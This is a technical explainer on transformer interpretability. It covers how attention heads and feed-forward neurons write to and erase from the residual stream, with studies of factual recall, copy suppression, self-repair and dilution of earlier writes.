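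The sign of a neuron's coefficient can also change which words it promotes. On technical text about negation, one Gemma neuron's coefficient reached 2.76, and the neuron promoted words such as "negative" and "positive". On phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", the coefficient was −4.53, and the same value vector promoted "until", "wait" and "wasn't". Both lists are needed to describe what this neuron adds to the stream. Avrahamy and colleagues note that their method also misses neurons that act outside the vocabulary directions, such as those that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence.

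## What attention heads write (2021–2024)

A feed-forward sublayer works only with the stream at its own position, so all information from elsewhere in the text arrives through attention. Studies of factual recall found that attention heads and feed-forward sublayers build an answer from many partial contributions. Other studies found heads that lower the scores of tokens that earlier components had promoted.

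### How a head writes

The vector that one head adds at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the head's internal vectors. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the destination's stream into a query, and $W_K$ turns each source's stream into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$. To produce what the head writes, the value matrix selects part of the source's content, and the output matrix turns it into a vector the size of the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) combine these two matrices into one, $W_{OV}$, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The attention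 update is the sum of all the heads' vectors.

Attention weights are never negative, so whether a head raises or lowers a token's score depends on $W_{OV}$. If $W_{OV}$ maps the residual stream at "Mary" to a vector that points along the output embedding of "Mary", the head copies the name. If the vector points in the opposite direction, attending to "Mary" makes the model less likely to predict it. The weights also add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, and many heads put their spare weight on the first token (an attention sink).

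Reading from a position does not change the residual stream there, so after a head copies "Mary" to the end of a sentence, the information is in both places.

A write can matter without favouring any output token, because later heads compute their own queries, keys and values from it. The standard example is induction, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Byron" attends one position back and adds information about "Ada" to the stream at "Byron". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Ada". It therefore attends to "Byron" and copies it, which raises the score of "Byron" as the next word. Leaving out normalisation, the match comes from one term in the induction head's attention score:

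$$(W_Q\, x_i)\cdot(W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1})$$

Position $i$ is the second "Ada", position $j$ is "Byron", and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the previous-token head. The term is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 Small by giving it random sequences of tokens, with each sequence repeated. Because the tokens were random, a head could predict the second run only by using the repetition. Two of the heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence and raised that token's score. In the study's main task, a grammatical one, later heads used the output of the same two heads to locate an earlier name rather than to copy the following word.

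### Crediting a head with its effect on the scores

For a component with output $c$, the direct logit attribution to token $w$ is the component's term in the sum of scores:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c) = \frac{1}{s}\, e_w \cdot c$$

As before, $e_w$ is the token's output embedding and $s$ is the divisor in the final normalisation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this number is the score the token would lose if $c$ were replaced with zeros while $s$ and every other component's output stayed at their original values. In practice, later components would react to the change, so the number measures only the direct effect. It therefore gives almost no credit to the previous-token head in the induction example, even though the prediction depends on that head, and gives full credit to a write even if a later component erases it.

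Because only differences between scores matter, researchers subtract the average score over the vocabulary or compare two tokens, such as "Mary" and "John". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up the Facts* that comparing two tokens can hide part of the computation. The difference between two names, for example, shows how the model picks the right name, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name. They also divide a head's effect on a score among the words it attended to, which is possible because the head's output is a sum over source positions.

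### How models recall facts

Factual recall is the clearest case of accumulation, because the answer is usually not in the prompt. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to retrieve "Apple" from its weights. Meng and colleagues studied this in 2022 by corrupting the input and testing which internal states restored the right answer. As Chughtai and colleagues summarise that work, early feed-forward sublayers add known facts about a subject to the stream at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the words that specify which fact is needed.

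Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the information from there to the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied the largest version of GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

In the first experiment, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt by setting the relevant attention weights to zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, since information might otherwise get through in the next layer. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.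 So the last position receives information about the relation first and then about the subject.

Geva and colleagues projected the subject's stream onto the vocabulary to see what it contained by then, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured what share of these occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words, and called this the attributes rate. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input embeddings. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", which can't be inferred from the spelling of his name.

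The vocabulary projection works poorly in early layers, so the method could account for some of the rise, but a further experiment makes it unlikely to account for all of it. When the researchers zeroed ten consecutive early feed-forward updates at the last subject token, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention updates instead lowered it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten updates is drastic and may disrupt later layers in other ways, but the difference suggests that the feed-forward sublayers supply most of these associations.

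The last step moves the answer to the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the top token of the attention update at the last position matched the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject.

The heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent at the subject. When attention produced the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's own projection was about 1,000, and the heads raised it to first place. They also depended on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave them the subject's stream from an early layer instead, the share of prompts with a successful extraction fell by up to half. Some associations appear to be stored in the heads as well. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's $W_{OV}$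 connected a subject token directly to the answer.

### Adding up partly right answers

Chughtai and colleagues examined the same process one head at a time, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, with 106 prompts covering ten relations. They split each head's contribution to the correct answer into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens. If one part was on average more than ten times as large as the other, they called the head a subject head or a relation head accordingly, and they called the rest mixed heads.

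Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the prompt. A head that produces "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt is about what country he is from. Relation heads promote many possible answers of the right type, such as a whole list of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average. Feed-forward sublayers at the last position also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

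The following invented scores illustrate how such components can together produce an answer that none of them ranks first. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the last column gives the probability of "Italy" if these three tokens were the only options.

| Component (invented scores) | Italy | Spain | Rome | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 42% |
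| Relation head | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 39% |
| Feed-forward sublayers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 37% |
| Sum | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 74% |

The subject head promotes "Rome" most, by a small margin, and the other two components promote "Spain" most. "Italy" wins because it is the only token that all three promote strongly. The wrong answers end up with lower totals, so no component has to remove them. In Pythia's actual output for this prompt, "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, so the partly right answers were still near the top.

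This account seems to conflict with the previous one, in which the last position uses the relation to pick out the right fact about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all concerned with countries. But Geva and colleagues measured the update from a whole attention sublayer, which is the sum of many heads' outputs, so the update's top token can be the right answer even if the individual heads are imprecise.

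Averaged over all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward sublayers 30%. These shares overstate how purely additive the process is, because the calculation left out several components that lowered the answer's score. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the rise in loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. For prompts about which country a landmark is in, the loss rose by 207% to 710%, depending on the group. Some groups mattered much less for other prompts. For example, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11% for prompts about the main nutrient in a food.

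Subject and relation are also less cleanly separated in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Its relation heads often favoured the correct answer while attending only to the relation's tokens. For example, one head produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, this head went back to promoting the same list of sports for everyone. An earlier head had evidently copied information about the athlete to the word "sport", and the relation head read it from there.

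### Heads that lower a token's score

While studying a simple grammatical task, Wang and colleagues found heads that oppose the model's prediction. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

Three name mover heads in the late layers do most of the final step, which is attending to "Mary" and copying it. In a test of this copying, passing the residual stream at a name through a name mover's $W_{OV}$ and then the output matrix put the same name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

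Another group, the S-inhibition heads, helps the model rule out "John" by adding information to the residual stream rather than by subtracting from John's score. These heads write which name occurred twice and where, and this changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to that name.

Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero), do directly lower the score of "Mary", the correct answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. They passed the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of $W_{OV}$ was reversed. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

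A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific rule. If earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again. Head 10.7 then lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated word is the right one, so the head lowers the score of the right answer, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

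The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's own score is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, the token's output embedding, which represents a prediction of that token, matches the token's own key better than any other key. This second test uses idealised inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not fully represent how the head works on real text.

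They therefore also tested the rule on running text. They replaced most of the head's output with its average, keeping only the parts that lower the scores of tokens the model was already predicting. They compared the resulting probabilities with those the model produced when the head's entire direct effect was replaced with its average. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of what the head does.

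The 2022 test of whether updates promote or eliminate tokens covered only feed-forward sub-updates, so it could not have detected this. Its conclusion that leading tokens usually lose their place because others overtake them may still hold for feed-forward sublayers, but it does not extend to every component.

Evidence from other models is less detailed. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best matched the attention pattern were among the three that most opposed the right answer in the name task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small to study why the model sometimes fails at it.

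### Self-repair

Suppression complicates ablation, a common way to find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what changes. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because later parts of the model compensated. Researchers call this self-repair.

Two mechanisms produced this self-repair. Backup heads, which had hardly copied the name before, began to copy it. The name movers' output normally makes these heads attend less to the name, so without that output they attend to it more. The two negative heads also suppressed less, because there was less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

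*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of the second mechanism. If one component raises a token's score by 1 and a later component lowers it by 0.7 as a result, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the later reduction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Direct logit attribution therefore measures the first component's effect as 1, while ablation measures it as 0.3.

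Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They removed whole attention sublayers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components made up for about 70% of the lost score. For removals in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention sublayers. For removals at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from feed-forward sublayers that had been lowering the top token's score and now lowered it less.

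Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads in several model families, including Llama-7B, on general text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair occurred for many late heads, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of it required no response from later components, because removing a head's output usually shortens the final stream, which shrinks the divisor $s$ and increases all the remaining contributions. For a token with a score of 15, a divisor 2% smaller adds about 0.3 points, enough to offset most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. By a rough estimate, this effect alone offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

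Self-repair alone is therefore weak evidence of erasure. A backup head that starts copying, or a smaller divisor, can restore a score even if no component opposed the original write. Showing erasure requires finding a later component that lowers the score in the intact model and lowers it less after the ablation, as the negative heads do.

### Removing a prediction or adding evidence against it

Copy suppression partially erases what the name movers write. The name movers add a vector along the output embedding of "Mary", and head 10.7 adds a smaller one in the opposite direction. This shrinks the name movers' contribution but doesn't necessarily destroy information.

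Suppose the stream gives "love" a score of 3 in two texts, and "love" has already occurred in only one of them. If head 10.7 lowers the score by 2 in that text, the scores become 1 and 3. The head has added evidence against "love" from elsewhere in the text, so two cases that had the same score can now be told apart at this position. The head can also erase a difference. If the scores were 3 in the text with the repetition and 1 in the other, both would end up at 1, and the texts would no longer differ along this direction.

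The effect on predictions supports the first reading for most text. Head 10.7 improves the model's next-token predictions, lowering the average loss. It does so while making the output less certain, which can look like a loss of information.

Part of this improvement may come from better-adjusted confidence, which can lower the loss without adding information. McDougall and colleagues report that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, but they also write that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. The second result would suggest that the head raises confidence, so its effect on calibration is unclear. In either case, the head does more than lower confidence across the board, because it picks out tokens that occurred earlier, which is information about the text.

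The suppressed prediction does become harder for some later components to read, though. Head 11.10 follows the same rule as head 10.7, one layer later. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, head 11.10 suppresses that token less because the prediction is weaker. Removing head 10.7's output from head 11.10's input makes head 11.10 suppress more.

Other traces of the prediction remain in the stream. Removing the name movers changes the input to later heads. McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of this change that lies along the output embedding of "Mary", and most backup heads still responded much as before. These heads must therefore detect the name movers' output through other directions in the stream, which a head that subtracts only along the output embedding would leave intact.

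## Components that erase earlier writes (2021–2024)

Copy suppression lowers the score of a prediction. A component might also remove an earlier write because later layers no longer use it, which would free part of the stream for new information. The clearest evidence for this comes from a small model in which six attention heads cancel most of what an earlier head wrote. In larger models, removal is harder to distinguish from dilution because the norm of the stream vector grows with depth, so an old write makes up a smaller share of it even if no component cancels the write.

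### The memory-management conjecture

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream, because many components share its limited number of dimensions. If every layer has four neurons per stream dimension, then by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension can write to the stream, and another 100 per dimension will read from it in the remaining layers. Attention heads also read from and write to the stream. The token embeddings and the output matrix mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for communication between layers, but the components could fill far more than that.

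Elhage and colleagues therefore compared the stream's dimensions to memory, and suggested that some neurons and heads do "memory management" by reading information and writing its negative. They had seen two hints of this in the weights of trained models. First, some neurons, called depletion neurons, have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Second, some heads attend mostly to the current token and have a matrix $W_{OV}$ with large negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If we ignore normalisation, a head that attends only to the current token, and whose $W_{OV}$ has an eigenvalue of −1 for the vector (4, 0), reads (4, 0) and writes (−4, 0), which cancels the original.

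These observations were only hints that components erase earlier writes. Elhage and colleagues noted that such components may delete information only under certain conditions, and an inactive neuron writes nothing. The count also doesn't show that a model has to delete anything, because it can store many features in overlapping directions with some interference between them.

### Neurons that suppress the token they detect

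In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons that fit the conjecture. They studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron either writes nothing or adds a positive multiple of its value vector. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons wrote nothing throughout a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, so counting neurons overstates the demand for space in the residual stream.

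Many of the active neurons in the first half of the network responded to a single word. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if, in a sample of over 5 million tokens, a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, less than half a percent of the neurons in its first 32 layers. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000 because each detects mostly different ones.

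Voita and colleagues then projected the detectors' value vectors onto the vocabulary and examined both the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens. The detector for "weather", in layer 5, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half if the value vectors were unrelated to the triggers. The researchers concluded that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity, as well as burying it under updates that help predict the next token, which had been the usual explanation.

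OPT uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, which strengthens the case that these writes erase information. When the current token is "weather", a write that lowers the score of "weather" also opposes the embedding the stream started with at that position. But the shared matrix also suggests another purpose. The stream initially gives a high score to the current token, which is rarely the right next word, so lowering that score improves the prediction whether or not it frees any space.

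The weights also don't show how much of the old embedding disappears, and Voita and colleagues did not compare the stream before and after these writes. Even if the whole embedding disappeared, the new write could still encode the word's identity. A later layer could recover the word "weather" from the vector that promotes "patterns" and "conditions", though perhaps not whether it began with a capital letter.

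The 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception. It had no permanently inactive neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises after each sublayer instead of before, so the pattern found in those models may not hold for models with a different design.

### Token information at the ends of words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured the residual stream itself. They started from the observation that tokenizers often split words at points unrelated to meaning. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the model has to combine these pieces before it can represent the word.

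To follow the pieces through the network, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply the stream by a learned matrix, to predict the current token, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one. They trained a separate probe for each layer and offset in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of general text.

They first tested the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of the subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell rapidly in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. The same drop appeared at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles (80,606 cases in Llama-2-7b) and at the ends of names. Over ordinary text as a whole, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined more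 gradually, while accuracy for the next token rose.

Two checks suggest that the probes did not fail simply because they had seen too few names in training. The first and middle tokens of the same subjects showed no comparable drop, and sequences from subjects were about as common in the training text as other sequences. Single-token subjects also kept information about the previous token, at rates near 100%. The drop therefore seems to depend on the model combining several tokens, not just on reaching the end of a name.

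Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probes give to the sequence's own tokens, minus any drop for tokens just before the sequence. They used it to split 500 Wikipedia articles into segments and collected the multi-token segments that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although some of the others were plausible phrases, such as "gold medalists". The drop is clear on average but doesn't reliably show how the model treats a particular word.

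A probe's failure also does not show that the information is gone. The meaning of "northeastern" largely determines which tokens spell it, so a model that represents the whole word has kept most of that information in another form. Later heads can also still read the earlier tokens' own streams. Because the researchers trained each probe on all kinds of tokens, it would miss information that the model moves to a different direction only at the ends of words. Training new probes on those positions alone would test this.

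### Six heads that remove another head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced an erasure from the component that wrote to the components that removed the write. They define erasure as three steps: a component writes to the stream, later components use what it wrote, and an erasing component then reads the write and adds its negative. To measure how much of a write $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they use the projection ratio:

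$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Suppose an early head writes (4, 0) and a later component adds (−3.6, 0). The stream becomes (0.4, 0), and its projection ratio is (0.4 × 4) / 16 = 0.1, so a tenth of the write remains. The ratio of the later update is (−3.6 × 4) / 16 = −0.9, so it removed 90% of the write. Unlike cosine similarity, the projection ratio depends on the size of the update, and it compares the update with one write instead of the whole stream.

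The researchers applied it to GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream. They ran the model on 300 samples of its training data and tracked each component's output through the layers. The most striking case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero). The stream's projection ratio onto this head's output was about 1 right after the head wrote and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of layer 2.

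Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against L0H2's output. The median projection ratio of their combined output was −0.907, so they typically removed 90.7% of the write. The middle half of cases ran from −0.700 to −1.128, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written and left a small write in the opposite direction.

A negative ratio alone does not show that these heads respond to L0H2. They might write the same vector whatever L0H2 does, or an earlier component might drive both L0H2 and the erasing heads, a case that Rushing and Nanda exclude from their definition of erasure. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting L0H2's output from the stream that the erasing heads use to compute their values. The heads still attended to the same positions but could no longer copy or negate what L0H2 had written. The stream's ratio after layer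 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output directly. The ratio fell again in later layers, so components there probably also contribute to the erasure.

The amount erased may vary partly because the normalisation step divides L0H2's write by a changing number, so the erasing heads don't receive its true size. Suppose L0H2 writes 4 and the erasing heads multiply what they read by −36. With a divisor of 40, they read 0.1 and write −3.6, which removes 90% of the original write. With a divisor of 32 they write −4.5, which is too much, and with a divisor of 50 they write −2.88, which leaves more than a quarter. Fixed weights can therefore erase accurately only where the divisor is fairly predictable.

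*Deep Delta Learning* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of plain addition, because to revise an earlier feature, a sublayer has to compute the feature's current value and add the difference between it and the new one. The paper proposes an update rule that reads the stream's value along a direction, compares it with a target and then writes the correction.

The GELU-4L result shows that trained heads can erase an earlier write, but it covers only one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues did not determine what L0H2's output was for or whether later layers used the cleared direction, so they confirmed the mechanism conjectured in 2021 but not the proposed reason for it.

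### False credit for the erased head

Janiak and colleagues also measured how far erasure misleads direct logit attribution, using 30 samples of training data. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between the two tokens' scores. They then did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from reading L0H2's output.

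The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the line of best fit had a slope of −0.613. Each additional point that L0H2 contributed to the scores was therefore offset by about 0.61 points from the erasing heads on average. This is less than the 90.7% of L0H2's output that they removed from the stream. The figures can differ because the projection ratio measures only changes along the direction of L0H2's output, while anything else the erasing heads write in response can also affect the scores.

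The researchers also constructed four prompts on which direct logit attribution wrongly suggests that L0H2 helped the model's prediction. They chose four tokens whose output embeddings align with L0H2's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python code), then wrote a prompt for each that made it the model's top prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for instance, the model scored "bottom" 1.07 points higher than "top".

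If L0H2 had done so, its contribution should have depended on the prompt. The researchers replaced the head's input with 300 different samples of unrelated text, and its apparent contribution hardly changed. The same test drastically changed the contributions of the four other heads with the most credit. L0H2 evidently pushes towards "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. Because the replacement texts were the same length as the prompts, the head may be responding mainly to a token's position.

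This test shows that L0H2 does not use the content of the prompt, but it would give the same result for a head that always wrote the same vector, even if no component erased that vector. The projection ratios and the patching test provide the evidence that the push mostly disappears. Attribution also remains correct as a sum, since the erasing heads receive the matching negative credit, but it is a mistake to interpret L0H2's share on its own. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the result by intervening on the model.

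### Erasing neurons in larger models

In larger models, the evidence for erasure mostly concerns token scores. McGrath and colleagues took self-repair by late feed-forward sublayers as a sign that these sublayers manage memory, though they called their first examples largely anecdotal.

Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of self-repair to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of a head just before the last feed-forward sublayer with that head's output on unrelated text, then looked at the tokens where the sublayer compensated most. On those tokens, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it did so less after the replacement. The sublayer as a whole often raised the score strongly, so measuring only its total update would have missed the erasing neuron.

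A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. For one late head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the layer offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This variation looks different from the behavior of the six heads in GELU-4L, which removed the same head's output on nearly every input. It fits better with the conditional deletion Elhage and colleagues mentioned, or with neurons that correct particular predictions.

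### Dilution in a growing stream

Dilution weakens an old write more when the stream grows faster. Ferrando and colleagues report in their survey that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of many language models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. The stream becomes 4.9 times as long, so an untouched write from layer 5 ends up with about a fifth of its original share of the length.

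Some growth follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers $L$ independent random writes of length 1. Their directions have nothing to do with each other, so the cross terms average out and the expected squared length of the sum is $L$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l \rVert^2 = L$$

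After 100 writes, the stream has a length of about 10, so each write makes up about a tenth of it. A new write would need a length of about 10 to overwrite the rest.

This makes the stream grow with the square root of depth, much more slowly than exponential growth, which requires updates that get larger as the stream does. If every update is perpendicular to the stream and $c$ times as long, each one multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$. With $c = 0.3$, the stream grows by 4.4% per update. Later layers must therefore produce larger outputs, although normalisation keeps their inputs at a constant size. The paper suggests that the learned scaling factors in the normalisation step make these outputs larger, because training penalises large values in the other weights.

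Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the sublayers' outputs grow more slowly than the residual stream. The size of an update relative to the stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. An early write should therefore lose most of its share of the stream in the first half, where each layer adds more relative to the stream's size.

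The word "dilution" can also refer to the opposite problem. *SiameseNorm* (2026) uses "signal dilution" to mean that deep layers have little effect on a stream whose norm is already very large. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes avoiding this by making each layer's contribution independent of the stream's current norm.

Growth of the residual stream could substitute for deletion. A layer can outweigh an earlier write by writing something larger, whereas cancelling it requires matching its actual size, which normalisation obscures. But the growth may also be a by-product of training. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a training method in which deeper layers start contributing later than shallow ones. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way, the stream grew more gently and closer to linearly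 with depth, while in ordinary models it quickly began to grow exponentially. Models can evidently be trained without such steep growth, which makes it less likely that the growth exists to clear old information.

### Telling deletion from dilution

Later sublayers read the normalised stream, so deletion and dilution both leave them with a weaker version of an old write. The table shows how each affects a write of (4, 0, 0) in a stream of (4, 3, 0). It also includes a third possibility, in which the model moves the information to a new direction.

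| Case | Later update | Resulting stream | Projection ratio | Cosine with the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Deletion | (−3.6, 0, 0) | (0.4, 3, 0) | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Dilution | (0, 37, 0) | (4, 40, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |
| Moving | (−4, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The projection ratio distinguishes deletion from dilution, while the cosine barely does. If a write fades only through dilution, its ratio stays near 1, no component has to write in the opposite direction, and other writes of the same age and size fade at a similar rate. If a write is deleted, its ratio falls, and the component responsible should be identifiable. L0H2's output meets both conditions for deletion. Its ratio fell from about 1 to 0.12, which growth in other directions could not have caused.

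The projection ratio can still be misleading when writes overlap. If an unrelated component adds (−1, 5, 0), the ratio drops to 0.75, even though that component was not responding to the earlier write. Patching distinguishes this overlap from a response to the earlier write, because an unrelated component's update stays the same when that write is hidden from it. The ratio also can't show whether information was deleted or moved. To find out, one has to look for the information elsewhere in the stream, for example with a newly trained probe.

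By these standards, the OPT detectors are good candidates for components that erase earlier writes, because their weights oppose the embeddings of the tokens that trigger them. However, there is no measurement of how much of each embedding they remove.

The fading at the ends of words in Llama is harder to classify. A larger residual stream norm does not by itself prevent a linear probe trained on that layer from recovering earlier information, because the probe can read the 4 from (4, 40, 0) as easily as from (4, 3, 0). Large new writes can interfere with the probe if they overlap with the direction it reads. Early feed-forward sublayers add many facts about a subject at the last token of its name, so the old token information might fade there because of interference, deletion or a move to new directions. Measuring the projection ratio of the original token embedding at those positions would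 help separate interference from the other two, particularly alongside a patching test.

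## What Ferrando et al. (2024) contributes to the case

"Ferrando et al. (2024)" normally refers to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a survey that Ferrando, Sarti, Bisazza and Costa-jussà released in April 2024 and last revised that October. It explains the additive view of transformers and reviews evidence of both addition and erasure, but reports no new experiments. Readers can easily confuse it with *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which presents a method for tracing a prediction back through a model and tests it on several models, including Llama 2. That method measures how much each update contributes to the residual stream, but its score can't show erasure.

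### One term for every head and neuron

The scores for the next token are a sum over the embedding and all the sublayers' updates. The *Primer* splits this sum further, because an attention update is itself a sum over heads and a feed-forward update is a sum over neurons. In the notation used so far, and leaving out constant biases:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(W h_0 + \sum_{l,h} W a_{l,h} + \sum_{l,i} m_{l,i}\, W v_{l,i}\Big)$$

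Here $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_{l,i}$ and $v_{l,i}$ are the coefficient and value vector of neuron $i$. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so each of its scores is a sum of 37,009 terms, including one for the embedding.

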